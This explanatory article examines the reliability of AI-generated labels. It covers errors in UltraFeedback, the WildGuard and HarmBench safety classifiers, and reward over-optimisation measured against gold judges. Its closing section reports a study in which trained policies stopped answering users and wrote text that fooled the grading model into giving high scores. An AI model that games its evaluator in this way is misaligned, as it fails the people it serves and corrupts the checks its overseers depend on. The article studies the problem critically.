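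Argilla trained its model, Notus 7B, on the new pairs and released it on 1 December 2023, according to Ollama's page for the model. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* states that the preference data was the only difference from Zephyr. Notus scored 7.30 on the chat test MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34, and its win rate on AlpacaEval was 91.4%, against Zephyr's 90.6%. Replacing half of the chosen answers and removing the known errors had hardly changed the results. One possible reason is that choosing by either grade usually gave an answer better than the random one it was paired with, so both models learned similar preferences. Nobody could have found the error from Zephyr's benchmark scores. Argilla found it by reading the answers, and could confirm it because the dataset kept GPT-4's critique with each score.

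### Rescoring the pairs with other models

Reading 60,000 pairs is slow, so later checks used other models to score them. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) ran a reward model called FsfairX over five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, where faults are easier to spot.

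Some of the mismatches will be pairs of nearly equal answers and others will be FsfairX's mistakes, so these figures are not error rates for GPT-4. HelpSteer, which human annotators scored, fell into the same range as UltraFeedback.

Djuhera and colleagues then trained eight models on each dataset with the same settings. Training on UltraFeedback raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 51.4. TuluDPO, a larger mixture that overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback, raised it to 54.0. The team's own mixture, UltraMix, raised it to 56.0 with 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. UltraMix draws on all five datasets and excludes pairs where FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher.

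It is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from removing doubtful labels, because the recipe also selected well-written prompts and adjusted the balance of subjects. A simpler first version, which kept well-written prompts and pairs whose labels FsfairX agreed with, beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on the Llama model. Its largest gain was 4.7 points on TruthfulQA, and without that benchmark its average would have been slightly below TuluDPO's. UltraFeedback includes questions from TruthfulQA. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had pointed this out to Argilla, which then warned that its TruthfulQA results were probably inaccurate. If the questions remained in UltraMix, they account for some of its gain on that benchmark. The first version did better on a Qwen model, where it stayed ahead of TuluDPO even without TruthfulQA.

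Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, tested suspect labels more directly. They had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each instruction, measured how similar in meaning each of the four model answers was to it, and looked for sets where these similarities conflicted with GPT-4's scores. One instruction asked who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*, and requested a short answer rather than a full sentence. GPT-4 gave 2.75 to the correct answer, "LaVern Baker", and 3.25 to an answer that named Cher and went on to an unrelated question about a poem. In this case, GPT-4 misjudged the answers, and Argilla's switch to averaged scores would not have corrected the error.

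The team trained Llama-3-8B on the 1% of sets that clashed most, once with GPT-4's labels and once with labels derived from the similarity scores. With DPO, the win rate on MT-Bench was 25.6% with GPT-4's labels and 28.8% with the similarity-based labels. With SimPO, a related method, GPT-4's labels did better, at 30.9% against 28.1%. Most of the other differences were small and favoured the similarity-based labels. One per cent of UltraFeedback is about 640 instructions, which may be too few to change a model much, whichever labels are used. The similarity-based labels also depended on another OpenAI model being right.

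Mismatches can also arise because two scorers apply different criteria. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, scored 500 random pairs from the binarised data with three reward models. The general-purpose model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which was not trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with the dataset's labels on 73.0% of pairs, and a second general-purpose model agreed on 74.6%. Both figures are in line with the 2025 audit. The third model, trained to rate safety, agreed on only 45.2%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

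That reading is plausible, since safety wasn't one of the four aspects GPT-4 rated, but 45.2% is weak support for it. On 500 pairs, the result is only just significantly below 50% (p = 0.033). A strong preference for helpful but unsafe answers should push agreement well below half wherever safety is at stake. Cui and colleagues had deliberately left safety conversations out of the dataset, so most pairs probably raised no safety issue for the safety scorer to measure, and a slight bias toward shorter or more guarded answers could produce the same figure. The result does show that a developer can't count on these labels to teach safety. Cui and colleagues also warned that models trained on them could still produce toxic or unethical output when prompted to.

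### Prometheus, JudgeLM and labels from programs

Other researchers used GPT-4's verdicts to train small language models as judges, to avoid paying for GPT-4 at every evaluation. Two well-known examples are Prometheus and JudgeLM, each released with its training data. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) reports that JudgeLM's 100,000 GPT-4 judgments cost about $4,000. Researchers have since used the same data to test whether GPT-4's labels are worth the price.

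Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, replaced GPT-4's labels with labels from short computer programs. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 Python functions that each score an answer on features a program can measure. One function checks whether an answer stays on the same topic from one part to the next, and deducts points for contradictions and for breaking off early. The team tested the functions on 500 labelled examples, kept the most accurate and combined their votes, giving more weight to functions that a statistical model estimated to be reliable. Claude writes the labelling rules once and never sees most of the answer pairs.

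For each dataset, they relabelled 20,000 pairs in this way and trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one on the programs' labels and one on GPT-4's. Claude's programs cost about $7 per dataset, compared with an estimated $296 to $364 for GPT-4's labels. The table shows the accuracy of the four reward models on test pairs from their own dataset and on RewardBench, a standard test that none of them had trained on.

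| Training labels | Own dataset | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | 97.2 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 55.7 | 46.0 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus, programs | 92.2 | 79.3 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM, programs | 82.8 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 61.6 |

Reward models trained on GPT-4's labels scored about 4 points higher on the datasets' own test pairs, while those trained on the programs' labels scored about 4 points higher on RewardBench. But guessing gives 50% on RewardBench, so all four reward models did poorly there. The reward model in the first row matched its own dataset's labels on 97% of pairs but was barely better than guessing on RewardBench, which shows that an evaluator can agree closely with its labeller and still be of little use on new material.

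On Prometheus, the programs matched the dataset's labels on 88.8% of test pairs, and the reward model trained on the programs' output reached 92.2%. If the two tests are comparable, the reward model was more accurate than the programs that labelled its training data, which suggests that some of the programs' mistakes were random.

The same group's 2025 experiment gives a reason to doubt the programs' advantage on RewardBench. GPT-4o wrote 52 programs for it, and the reward models were smaller, at 2 billion parameters. With Prometheus data, reward models trained on GPT-4's labels scored 91.9% on the Chat part of RewardBench and 82.3% on Reasoning, compared with 75.0% and 59.5% for those trained on the programs' labels. The programs' labels did better only on Chat Hard, by 2 points (and by 9 with JudgeLM data). Better programs could explain why the programs' results on Chat improved in 2026,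 but not why accuracy with GPT-4's labels from the same dataset fell from 91.9% to 68.4% on Chat with a larger reward model. The 2025 training sets were about three times as large, and the base model was different. Until someone tests both kinds of label in a setup where GPT-4's do well, the 2026 result shows only that the programs' labels can compete with GPT-4's when the evaluator is weak.

One advantage of programs is that people can read and correct them. Huang and colleagues found that adding decorative formatting to one of two equally good answers changed the programs' verdict in 23.1% of cases. After they had Claude Code, a coding agent, remove the bonus points that some functions gave for numbered lists, bullets and headings, the figure fell to 13.7%. The decorated answer still won 53.3% of the time, slightly more than the 48.9% before the edit, so deleting these explicit bonuses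 did not eliminate the preference for formatting.

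## WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier: safety classifiers trained on GPT-4 labels

UltraFeedback's scores did not cover safety, so developers needed another source of safety labels. A safety classifier reads a request, an answer or both and decides whether the text is harmful. Companies put these classifiers between users and a chat model, and researchers use them to count how often a model does something it should refuse. Two well-known examples from 2024, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier, were trained mostly on GPT-4's labels. Both teams also collected human labels to check the result.

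### How WildGuard's training set came together

WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter classifier from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities. It predicts whether a user's request is harmful, whether a model's answer refuses the request, and whether the answer is harmful. Refusal needs a separate label because a harmless answer can still be unhelpful. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a refusal and a correct explanation would both be labeled harmless.

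Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, assembled 86,759 training items: 48,783 requests on their own and 37,976 requests with an answer.

| Source | Items | Writer of the requests | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic requests with answers | 35,642 | Mainly GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Synthetic requests alone | 36,237 | Mainly GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Answers that are hard to classify | 3,501 | Mainly GPT-4 | The instruction given to GPT-4 |
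| Real conversations | 1,888 | Users of chatbots | OpenAI's moderation service |
| Older safety datasets | 9,491 | Annotators | GPT-4 |

For the synthetic part, the team gave GPT-4 a type of harm and a narrow topic, and asked for realistic requests that a model should refuse. The team also asked for harmless requests that look alarming, and had some of both kinds rewritten to be harder to classify. Several language models then wrote one refusal and one compliant answer to each request. GPT-4, which had written most of the requests, labelled the results on all three questions, and the team moved any item whose label didn't match the intended one.

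To create hard-to-classify answers, the team studied the mistakes of an early version of the classifier. Many of these mistakes involved compliant answers that opened with a warning, so the team had GPT-4 write more answers like them. The team labeled each one according to what it had asked GPT-4 to write, and considered further filtering unnecessary.

People wrote the requests in the last row, but GPT-4 labelled them as harmful or not. This includes about 3,100 requests that had already appeared in Aegis, a safety dataset with harm labels from human annotators. According to the paper, none of the safety labels used in training came from a person.

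In its published prompt, the team asked GPT-4 whether the request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies" but didn't define those policies. What WildGuard classifies as a harmful request therefore depends largely on what GPT-4 judged an assistant should decline.

### The 500-item audit

To check GPT-4's labels, Rao and colleagues had annotators label a sample of 500 items. They recruited the annotators through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and accepted only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. The table compares the results of this check with agreement among the three annotators who labelled each item of a separate test set.

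| Question | GPT-4's agreement with the annotators' vote (audit) | Fleiss' kappa among annotators (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 92% | 0.55 |
| Is the answer harmful? | 82% | 0.50 |
| Does the answer refuse? | 95% | 0.72 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels are high quality. This is reasonable for requests and refusals, but the 82% agreement on harmful answers is weaker than it looks. In the test set, people marked 299 of 1,766 answers as harmful, so a labeller that called every answer harmless would have agreed with them 83% of the time. If the audited items had the same mix, and GPT-4 used each label as often as people did, 82% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.84 for requests and 0.89 for refusals.

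The paper doesn't give the audit's mix of harmful and harmless answers. The training set was probably richer in harmful answers, because each harmful request came with both a compliant answer and a refusal. If 30% of the audited answers were harmful, kappa would be 0.57. Whatever the mix, if the audit is representative, nearly 7,000 of the training set's 37,976 labels for answers differ from what a majority of annotators would have chosen.

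People also find these judgments difficult. Given the test set's mix of labels, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 on requests means that two annotators agree roughly 78% of the time, and 0.50 on answers means roughly 85%. On requests, GPT-4 matched the majority label far more often than two annotators matched each other. On answers, it matched the majority slightly less often than two annotators matched each other, although the two figures come from different samples.

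The audit counted the disagreements but didn't separate random errors from consistent ones, such as excusing harmful answers that contain a warning. WildGuard would be more likely to learn the consistent errors.

### A test set that GPT-4 helped to correct

The test set has just over 1,700 exchanges from the same synthetic source as the training data. Rao and colleagues took the majority vote of the three annotators and dropped items on which no two agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the whole set and manually rechecked the items where its labels differed from the annotators'.

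Reviewing only the items where GPT-4 and the annotators disagree takes little work and finds annotators' slips. But because there are only two possible labels, every correction changes a label to the one GPT-4 chose. If GPT-4 and the annotators make the same mistake, nobody looks at the item again.

Suppose the annotators' vote is wrong on 80 of 1,000 items. GPT-4 is right on 50 of these and makes the same mistake on the other 30. It is also wrong on 70 items that the annotators got right. GPT-4's true accuracy is therefore 90%, but before the re-inspection it agrees with the test labels on only 88% of items. A perfect inspector then looks at the 120 disagreements and corrects the annotators' 50 mistakes, which raises the agreement to 93%. The test labels are now more accurate, but GPT-4's score has gone from two points below its true accuracy to three points above it. If GPT-4's verdict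 sometimes sways the inspector, the score is inflated further.

A classifier trained on GPT-4's labels would share part of this advantage, and would benefit more than one trained on other labels. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed, so the effect could be negligible.

Rao and colleagues report results as F1, which combines the share of harmful items that a classifier finds with the share of the items it flags that are correct. On this test, WildGuard scored higher than GPT-4 on harmful requests (88.9 to 87.9) but lower on harmful answers (75.4 to 77.3) and refusals (88.6 to 92.4). The comparison on public benchmarks is more convincing, because other teams had labelled most of them. WildGuard averaged 86.1 on requests there, against GPT-4's 84.6, and 82.4 on answers, against 82.0. Measured against human judgments, WildGuard roughly matched the much larger model that had labelled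 its training data, as one would expect if many of GPT-4's mistakes were random.

### How the labels lost their source

The training set has stayed in use longer than the version of GPT-4 that labelled it. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) used it to train a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters. They write that the set provides "human-annotated labels" for request safety, answer safety and refusals, and that they used these labels unchanged. The WildGuard paper does not support this description, since people labelled only the test set and the 500 audited items. The confusion may come from Rao and colleagues' release of the training and test sets under one name, WildGuardMix.

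Zaratiana and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 add a more specific category of harm to the items already marked unsafe. Items marked safe received the category "benign" automatically. A harmful request that GPT-4 had missed therefore got a second wrong label without any model reading it again. The researchers caution that GPT-4.1's labels provide only weak supervision, but do not say the same of the labels they inherited from GPT-4.

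They also examined cases where their classifier disagreed with human or other benchmark labels, and concluded that the benchmark was often wrong. One benchmark gave a "safe" label to a message about hiding in a bathroom until everyone had left and then taking everything. Another item, labelled unsafe, was a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*. WildGuard's training data marks a similar question about Captain Ahab's social security number as harmless, so a classifier trained on it would probably clear the question about Frodo. The criticism of these labels is fair, but the team looked only at disagreements, so it could not find benchmark errors that had raised the classifier's score.

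A benchmark described as "human-annotated" can also contain labels decided by models alone. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, use this description for GuardZoo. They took 6,939 of its 32,460 items from WildGuardMix and the rest from eight other datasets, then replaced the old labels with votes from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Where all three models agreed on whether an item was unsafe and on the type of harm, their label was kept. This settled 20,133 items (62%), and people decided the other 12,327. Any mistake that all three models share therefore remains in the benchmark.

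### Reasons and revisions from a second model

A later model can also add explanations to existing labels. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, labelled exchanges from WildGuardMix and asked it to explain why each was harmful or harmless. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the explanations. They describe the data as "hybrid human and LLM-annotated", which is true of WildGuardMix as a whole.

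If GPT-4's label was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 had to argue for the wrong answer. Sreedhar and colleagues also filtered out explanations that mentioned the given label. The remaining explanations read as if the model had reached the verdict independently, which makes a mistaken label harder to spot. They acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse whether the explanations were correct.

The explanations raised the classifier's average F1 on safety benchmarks from 0.832 to 0.841. Training on a random 5,000 examples worked as well as training on the full set, with an F1 of 0.842. This weakens the case for model labels, because people could realistically label 5,000 exchanges. The WildGuard team paid its annotators $4,305 in total for the audit and three labels on each exchange in the test set.

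A second model may instead overwrite the labels. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) did this for a commercial safety classifier that marks content as passed or failed. They pooled private company data with many public datasets, including WildGuard's human-labelled test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated reasoning and a proposed label for each item, and the researchers audited samples of the changes.

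For text, Gemini's label differed from the original on 10,079 of 48,218 items, or 21%. Of these, 9,738 changed from failed to passed and only 341 from passed to failed. Avinash and colleagues explain that many of the original labels relied on keywords and ignored context. This could well be true, but a teacher that was more lenient than the original labellers would produce the same pattern. Fresh human labels on a random sample of the changed items could distinguish the two explanations. In describing its audits, the team doesn't say how often the auditors sided with Gemini.

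The total of 48,218 equals the training and test items combined, so Gemini appears to have revised the test labels too. Testing a classifier on labels from its own teacher model gives it an advantage over competitors such as WildGuard. Avinash and colleagues also converted the text items to synthetic speech and reused the labels, so any mistake in a text label also appears in the audio data.

### HarmBench's fifteen rounds of distillation

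*HarmBench* is a benchmark that measures how often language models carry out harmful requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed a classifier to determine, from a description of a harmful behaviour and a model's response, whether the response was an instance of that behaviour. A clear attempt counts even if it fails, such as a program that contains errors. A response that only discusses the behaviour doesn't count, nor does one that is harmful in an unrelated way.

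The team had people label about 600 responses, a mix of ones the classifier had judged positive and negative. It then adjusted GPT-4's instructions until GPT-4's verdicts closely matched the majority human label on this set.

To make a cheaper and more stable judge, the team trained Llama 2 13B Chat to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. In each round, the team generated 10,000 to 15,000 responses from 10 to 20 chat models, and both GPT-4 and the current classifier judged them. When the two disagreed, the team added the response to the training set with GPT-4's label. It then trained the original Llama 2 again on all the data collected so far. Over 15 rounds, the classifier's agreement with GPT-4 and its accuracy on the human labels both rose steadily.

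Keeping only disagreements avoids training on cases the classifier already handles, but it also concentrates GPT-4's mistakes in the new training data. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong on 4% of 10,000 responses and the small classifier is wrong on 5%, independently. They will disagree on 480 responses that GPT-4 got right and 380 that it got wrong, so 44% of the new training examples will have a wrong label. The problem is smaller in early rounds, when most disagreements come from the small classifier's errors, and smaller still if both models tend to fail on the same items. The rising accuracy on human labels suggests that the useful corrections outweighed the bad ones, but further rounds would have added a growing share of wrong labels.

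The final classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of the validation set, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was given another research group's instructions for this comparison, so the result doesn't establish that the classifier agrees with people more often than the GPT-4 setup that labeled its training data. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 agreed with people when it used the instructions that produced those labels.

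A separate test suggests that the instructions mattered. On responses that were harmful but did not match the behaviour described, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time, while GPT-4, using the other group's instructions, was right 78.7% of the time. Such responses don't count under HarmBench's rules, which the small classifier had learned.

The 93.2% figure is also probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same human labels to tune GPT-4's instructions and to track progress between rounds. The paper doesn't report agreement among the annotators, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement was left.

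Mazeika and colleagues also trained a smaller classifier, based on Mistral 7B, on half of the same data. Developers can use it during development and save the main classifier for the final test. They report 41 errors by the main classifier and 51 by the smaller one, with 26 in common. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect only three or four in common. (The smaller classifier's reported agreement of 88.6% would imply nearly 70 errors, but even then the expected overlap is about five.) The team considers the two classifiers distinct enough for their separate roles. Still, the smaller classifier repeats more than half of the main classifier's errors, despite having a different base model. Either both learned these mistakes from the GPT-4 labels they were trained on, or most judges would find these items difficult.

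### The classifier on other people's labels

Within months, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), another safety benchmark, provided an independent check by comparing six candidate judges on 300 exchanges. Of these, 200 came from attempts to get harmful responses from models. Three experts labelled these 200 and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The other 100 came from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming wording.

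The HarmBench classifier agreed with the reference labels on 78.3% of the 300 exchanges, and GPT-4 agreed on 90.3%. Llama-3-70B, an open model given suitable instructions but no extra training, agreed on 90.7%. GPT-4, again using the other group's instructions, now ranked above the HarmBench classifier, reversing the earlier result. Chao had helped to write those instructions, which may have given GPT-4 a slight advantage, just as HarmBench's own rules had favoured its classifier.

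The published error rates imply that 190 of the exchanges were harmless and 110 harmful. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 51 harmless exchanges and missed 14 harmful ones, while GPT-4 wrongly flagged 19 and missed 10. Chao and colleagues note that many of the false alarms came from the XSTest questions. If all 51 did, the classifier agreed with the experts on 93% of the other 200 exchanges, almost exactly its original score. If some did not, its agreement on those 200 was lower.

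Rao and colleagues also tested the HarmBench classifier when they evaluated WildGuard. The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful answers on four human-labelled datasets. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF are older datasets, and the WildGuard team's annotators labelled the other two.

| Human-labelled set | HarmBench classifier (Llama 2) | Smaller version (Mistral) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 77.1 | 75.2 | 86.1 |
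| XSTest, with answers | 64.5 | 72.0 | 91.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 60.0 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
| WildGuard test set | 45.7 | 60.1 | 77.3 |

GPT-4 was ahead on all four, though the one-sided re-inspection helped it on WildGuard's test set. The smaller HarmBench classifier had done worse than the larger one on HarmBench's human labels but did much better on WildGuard's, so the validation score didn't even predict which of two closely related classifiers would do better elsewhere.

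The more recent *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the classifier's results can be unstable, but not whether they are wrong. The researchers had five models summarise benchmark prompts instead of responding to them. This increased the number of outputs flagged as harmful on most benchmarks but tended to reduce it on HarmBench, where, for one Mistral model, 39 outputs went from flagged to unflagged for every one that changed the other way. The reduction may be correct under HarmBench's rules, because summarising a harmful request is not the same as carrying it out. The researchers also moved the prompts into new subject areas, such as finance and sport, and found that results varied more between areas on HarmBench than on the other benchmarks. They conclude that current classifiers often underestimate harm in specialised language. But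 they had no human labels for these outputs, so the variation may come from differences in the models' behaviour rather than classifier errors.

### Why 93% became 78%

One possible reason for a lower score on new data is a different mix of harmful and harmless items. If a share $\pi$ of the items is harmful, the classifier misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, its agreement with people is

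$$A = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

On JailbreakBench, $m$ was 12.7% and $f$ was 26.8%. With these rates, agreement would range from 73.2%, if every item were harmless, to 87.3%, if every item were harmful. No mix of harmful and harmless items gives 93.2%, so the error rates themselves must have changed between the two datasets.

The most likely cause is that HarmBench, by design, contains only harmful behaviours. A response that carried out the described behaviour was therefore nearly always harmful, so the classifier could score well just by checking whether the response matched the description. A helpful answer to an XSTest question about killing a Python process also matches its description, but it is harmless. HarmBench's written rules exclude benign responses, but its validation set could hardly test whether the classifier had learned that rule.

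Each dataset also defines harm through its own categories and instructions, so a classifier and a new set of annotators sometimes disagree because they follow different policies. Rao and colleagues note that a classifier built on another definition may score lower on their test without being less accurate by its own standard.

Safety classifiers can score lower on new inputs even when the labelling method stays the same. Mo and colleagues used one procedure to relabel all of GuardZoo, then trained existing safety classifiers on seven of its sources and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and a dataset from OpenAI. F1 for unsafe messages fell from 90.5 to 66.1 for Llama Guard 3 and from 91.3 to 36.9 for Qwen3Guard, both with 8 billion parameters. Part of this drop may be because unsafe messages are rarer in the new sources, which tends to lower F1. Accuracy, which is less sensitive to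 how rare unsafe messages are, fell from 88.2% to 84.8% for Llama Guard 3 and from 89.0% to 81.5% for Qwen3Guard.

A developer who wants to replace human labels with a classifier, or with the model that labelled its training data, therefore needs human labels on the kind of text the replacement will label, whichever statistical test they use to decide. A small amount of training data from the same setting can also help. When Rao and colleagues removed the 1,888 real user requests from WildGuard's training set, about 2% of the total, its F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which also consists of real user requests. OpenAI's moderation service had labelled those 1,888 requests, but it scored only 25.4 on ToxicChat, compared with 70.8 for the full WildGuard. WildGuard therefore probably gained more from the examples of how real users write than from the moderation service's labels.

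## Training against a stand-in for people: the gold-judge experiments

The tests of safety classifiers used fixed sets of answers, but a policy's answers change during training, shifting towards whatever its evaluator overrates. To find out when true quality stops rising, people would have to judge fresh answers at many points in training for every evaluator under comparison, which is too expensive. In a gold-judge experiment, researchers instead pick a model and define its judgments as the truth. This gold judge labels the data used to train a smaller evaluator, the evaluator's scores are used to train the policy, and the gold judge grades the policy's answers. Because the gold judge can score any answer at any step, researchers can plot "true" quality alongside the evaluator's score throughout training.

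### A reward model in the place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers, the gold judge scored both, and the higher-scoring answer was always labeled the better one. The team held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train evaluators of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

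The team then optimised against each evaluator in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the unchanged policy writes n answers and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest. The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. The team measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers and is zero when the policies are identical. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

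With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the evaluator's errors offset this rise. Both depend on the evaluator and the method. Suppose that for best-of-n, $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.25, and the evaluator's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$.

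| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Evaluator's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, or about 150 answers. A developer who saw only the evaluator's score would continue past that point. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is 1.36 at $d = 2.7$, and the curve falls back to zero at $d = 7.4$.

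Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger evaluators had a smaller $\beta$, so optimizing against them raised the gold score for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, evaluators of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's. Gao and colleagues had thought the larger policy might exploit the evaluator sooner.

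One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter evaluator picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold judge scored 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold judge scored −0.34.

Random error alone can't explain a gold score that falls. If the evaluator's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then each extra point of score brings on average

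$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of quality. With noise a third as variable as quality, that is 0.75. The developer gets less than the score suggests, but quality never goes down. For that, the evaluator's errors must get worse as the policy leaves the range of answers the evaluator learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example: if longer answers are always better in the training data, the evaluator may learn that longer is better without limit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubric judges in similar terms, with the score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Over-optimisation is then training that raises the bias term.

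### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they had no neat formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. In a simplified setting, where the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain in gold score cannot exceed

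$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so it reflects how much labels on one prompt help with another. The second term holds because the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and no evaluator can do better than pick the best of those.

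The formula suggests that collecting more labels does little to make up for weak ones, though the hope that it would is much of the appeal of model labels. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 10%. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence allowed in training should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons would allow about 2.3 more units.

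To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest evaluator, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The team could reliably distinguish the two logarithmic forms only with the larger evaluators and noise-free labels. The peak score still grew slowly when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

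The formula gives an upper limit on what anyone could gain from the data, and this limit levels off instead of falling. The 2022 curves fall because they come from following one imperfect evaluator too far. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They used best-of-n and reweighted answers they had already generated. The reweighting imitates reinforcement learning but can't produce a kind of answer that the starting policy never wrote.

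### A reasoning model as the gold judge

Gao and colleagues cautioned that their policies were too weak to manipulate an evaluator, and that their curves might not hold for policies that could. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the experiment with much stronger models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort, and it scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. They trained evaluators from Qwen3 models on its scores for about 164,000 examples.

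Some evaluators, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the gold judge's score directly. Others, with up to 8 billion, learned to reason first. These began by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then practised with reinforcement learning, which rewarded a predicted score $\hat{s}$ according to its distance from the gold score $s$:

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

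A score that is off by 3 earns 0.89, and one that is off by 9 earns 0. The practice mainly stopped the evaluators from producing malformed output, which they had done 5–10% of the time.

The team used the evaluators to train policies from three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on new prompts, and the gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

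With non-reasoning evaluators, over-optimisation appeared at every size. Most policies ended up with the maximum score of 9 from their own evaluator while their gold scores dropped. A larger evaluator generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the drop but didn't prevent it.

With reasoning evaluators of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues found the reason when they read the outputs. In the 100 examples they inspected from one Llama policy, the policy consistently failed to do what the user had asked and instead wrote text that misled the gold judge into giving high marks. The gold judge's instructions already warned against answers written to win a high score. The team rewrote those instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

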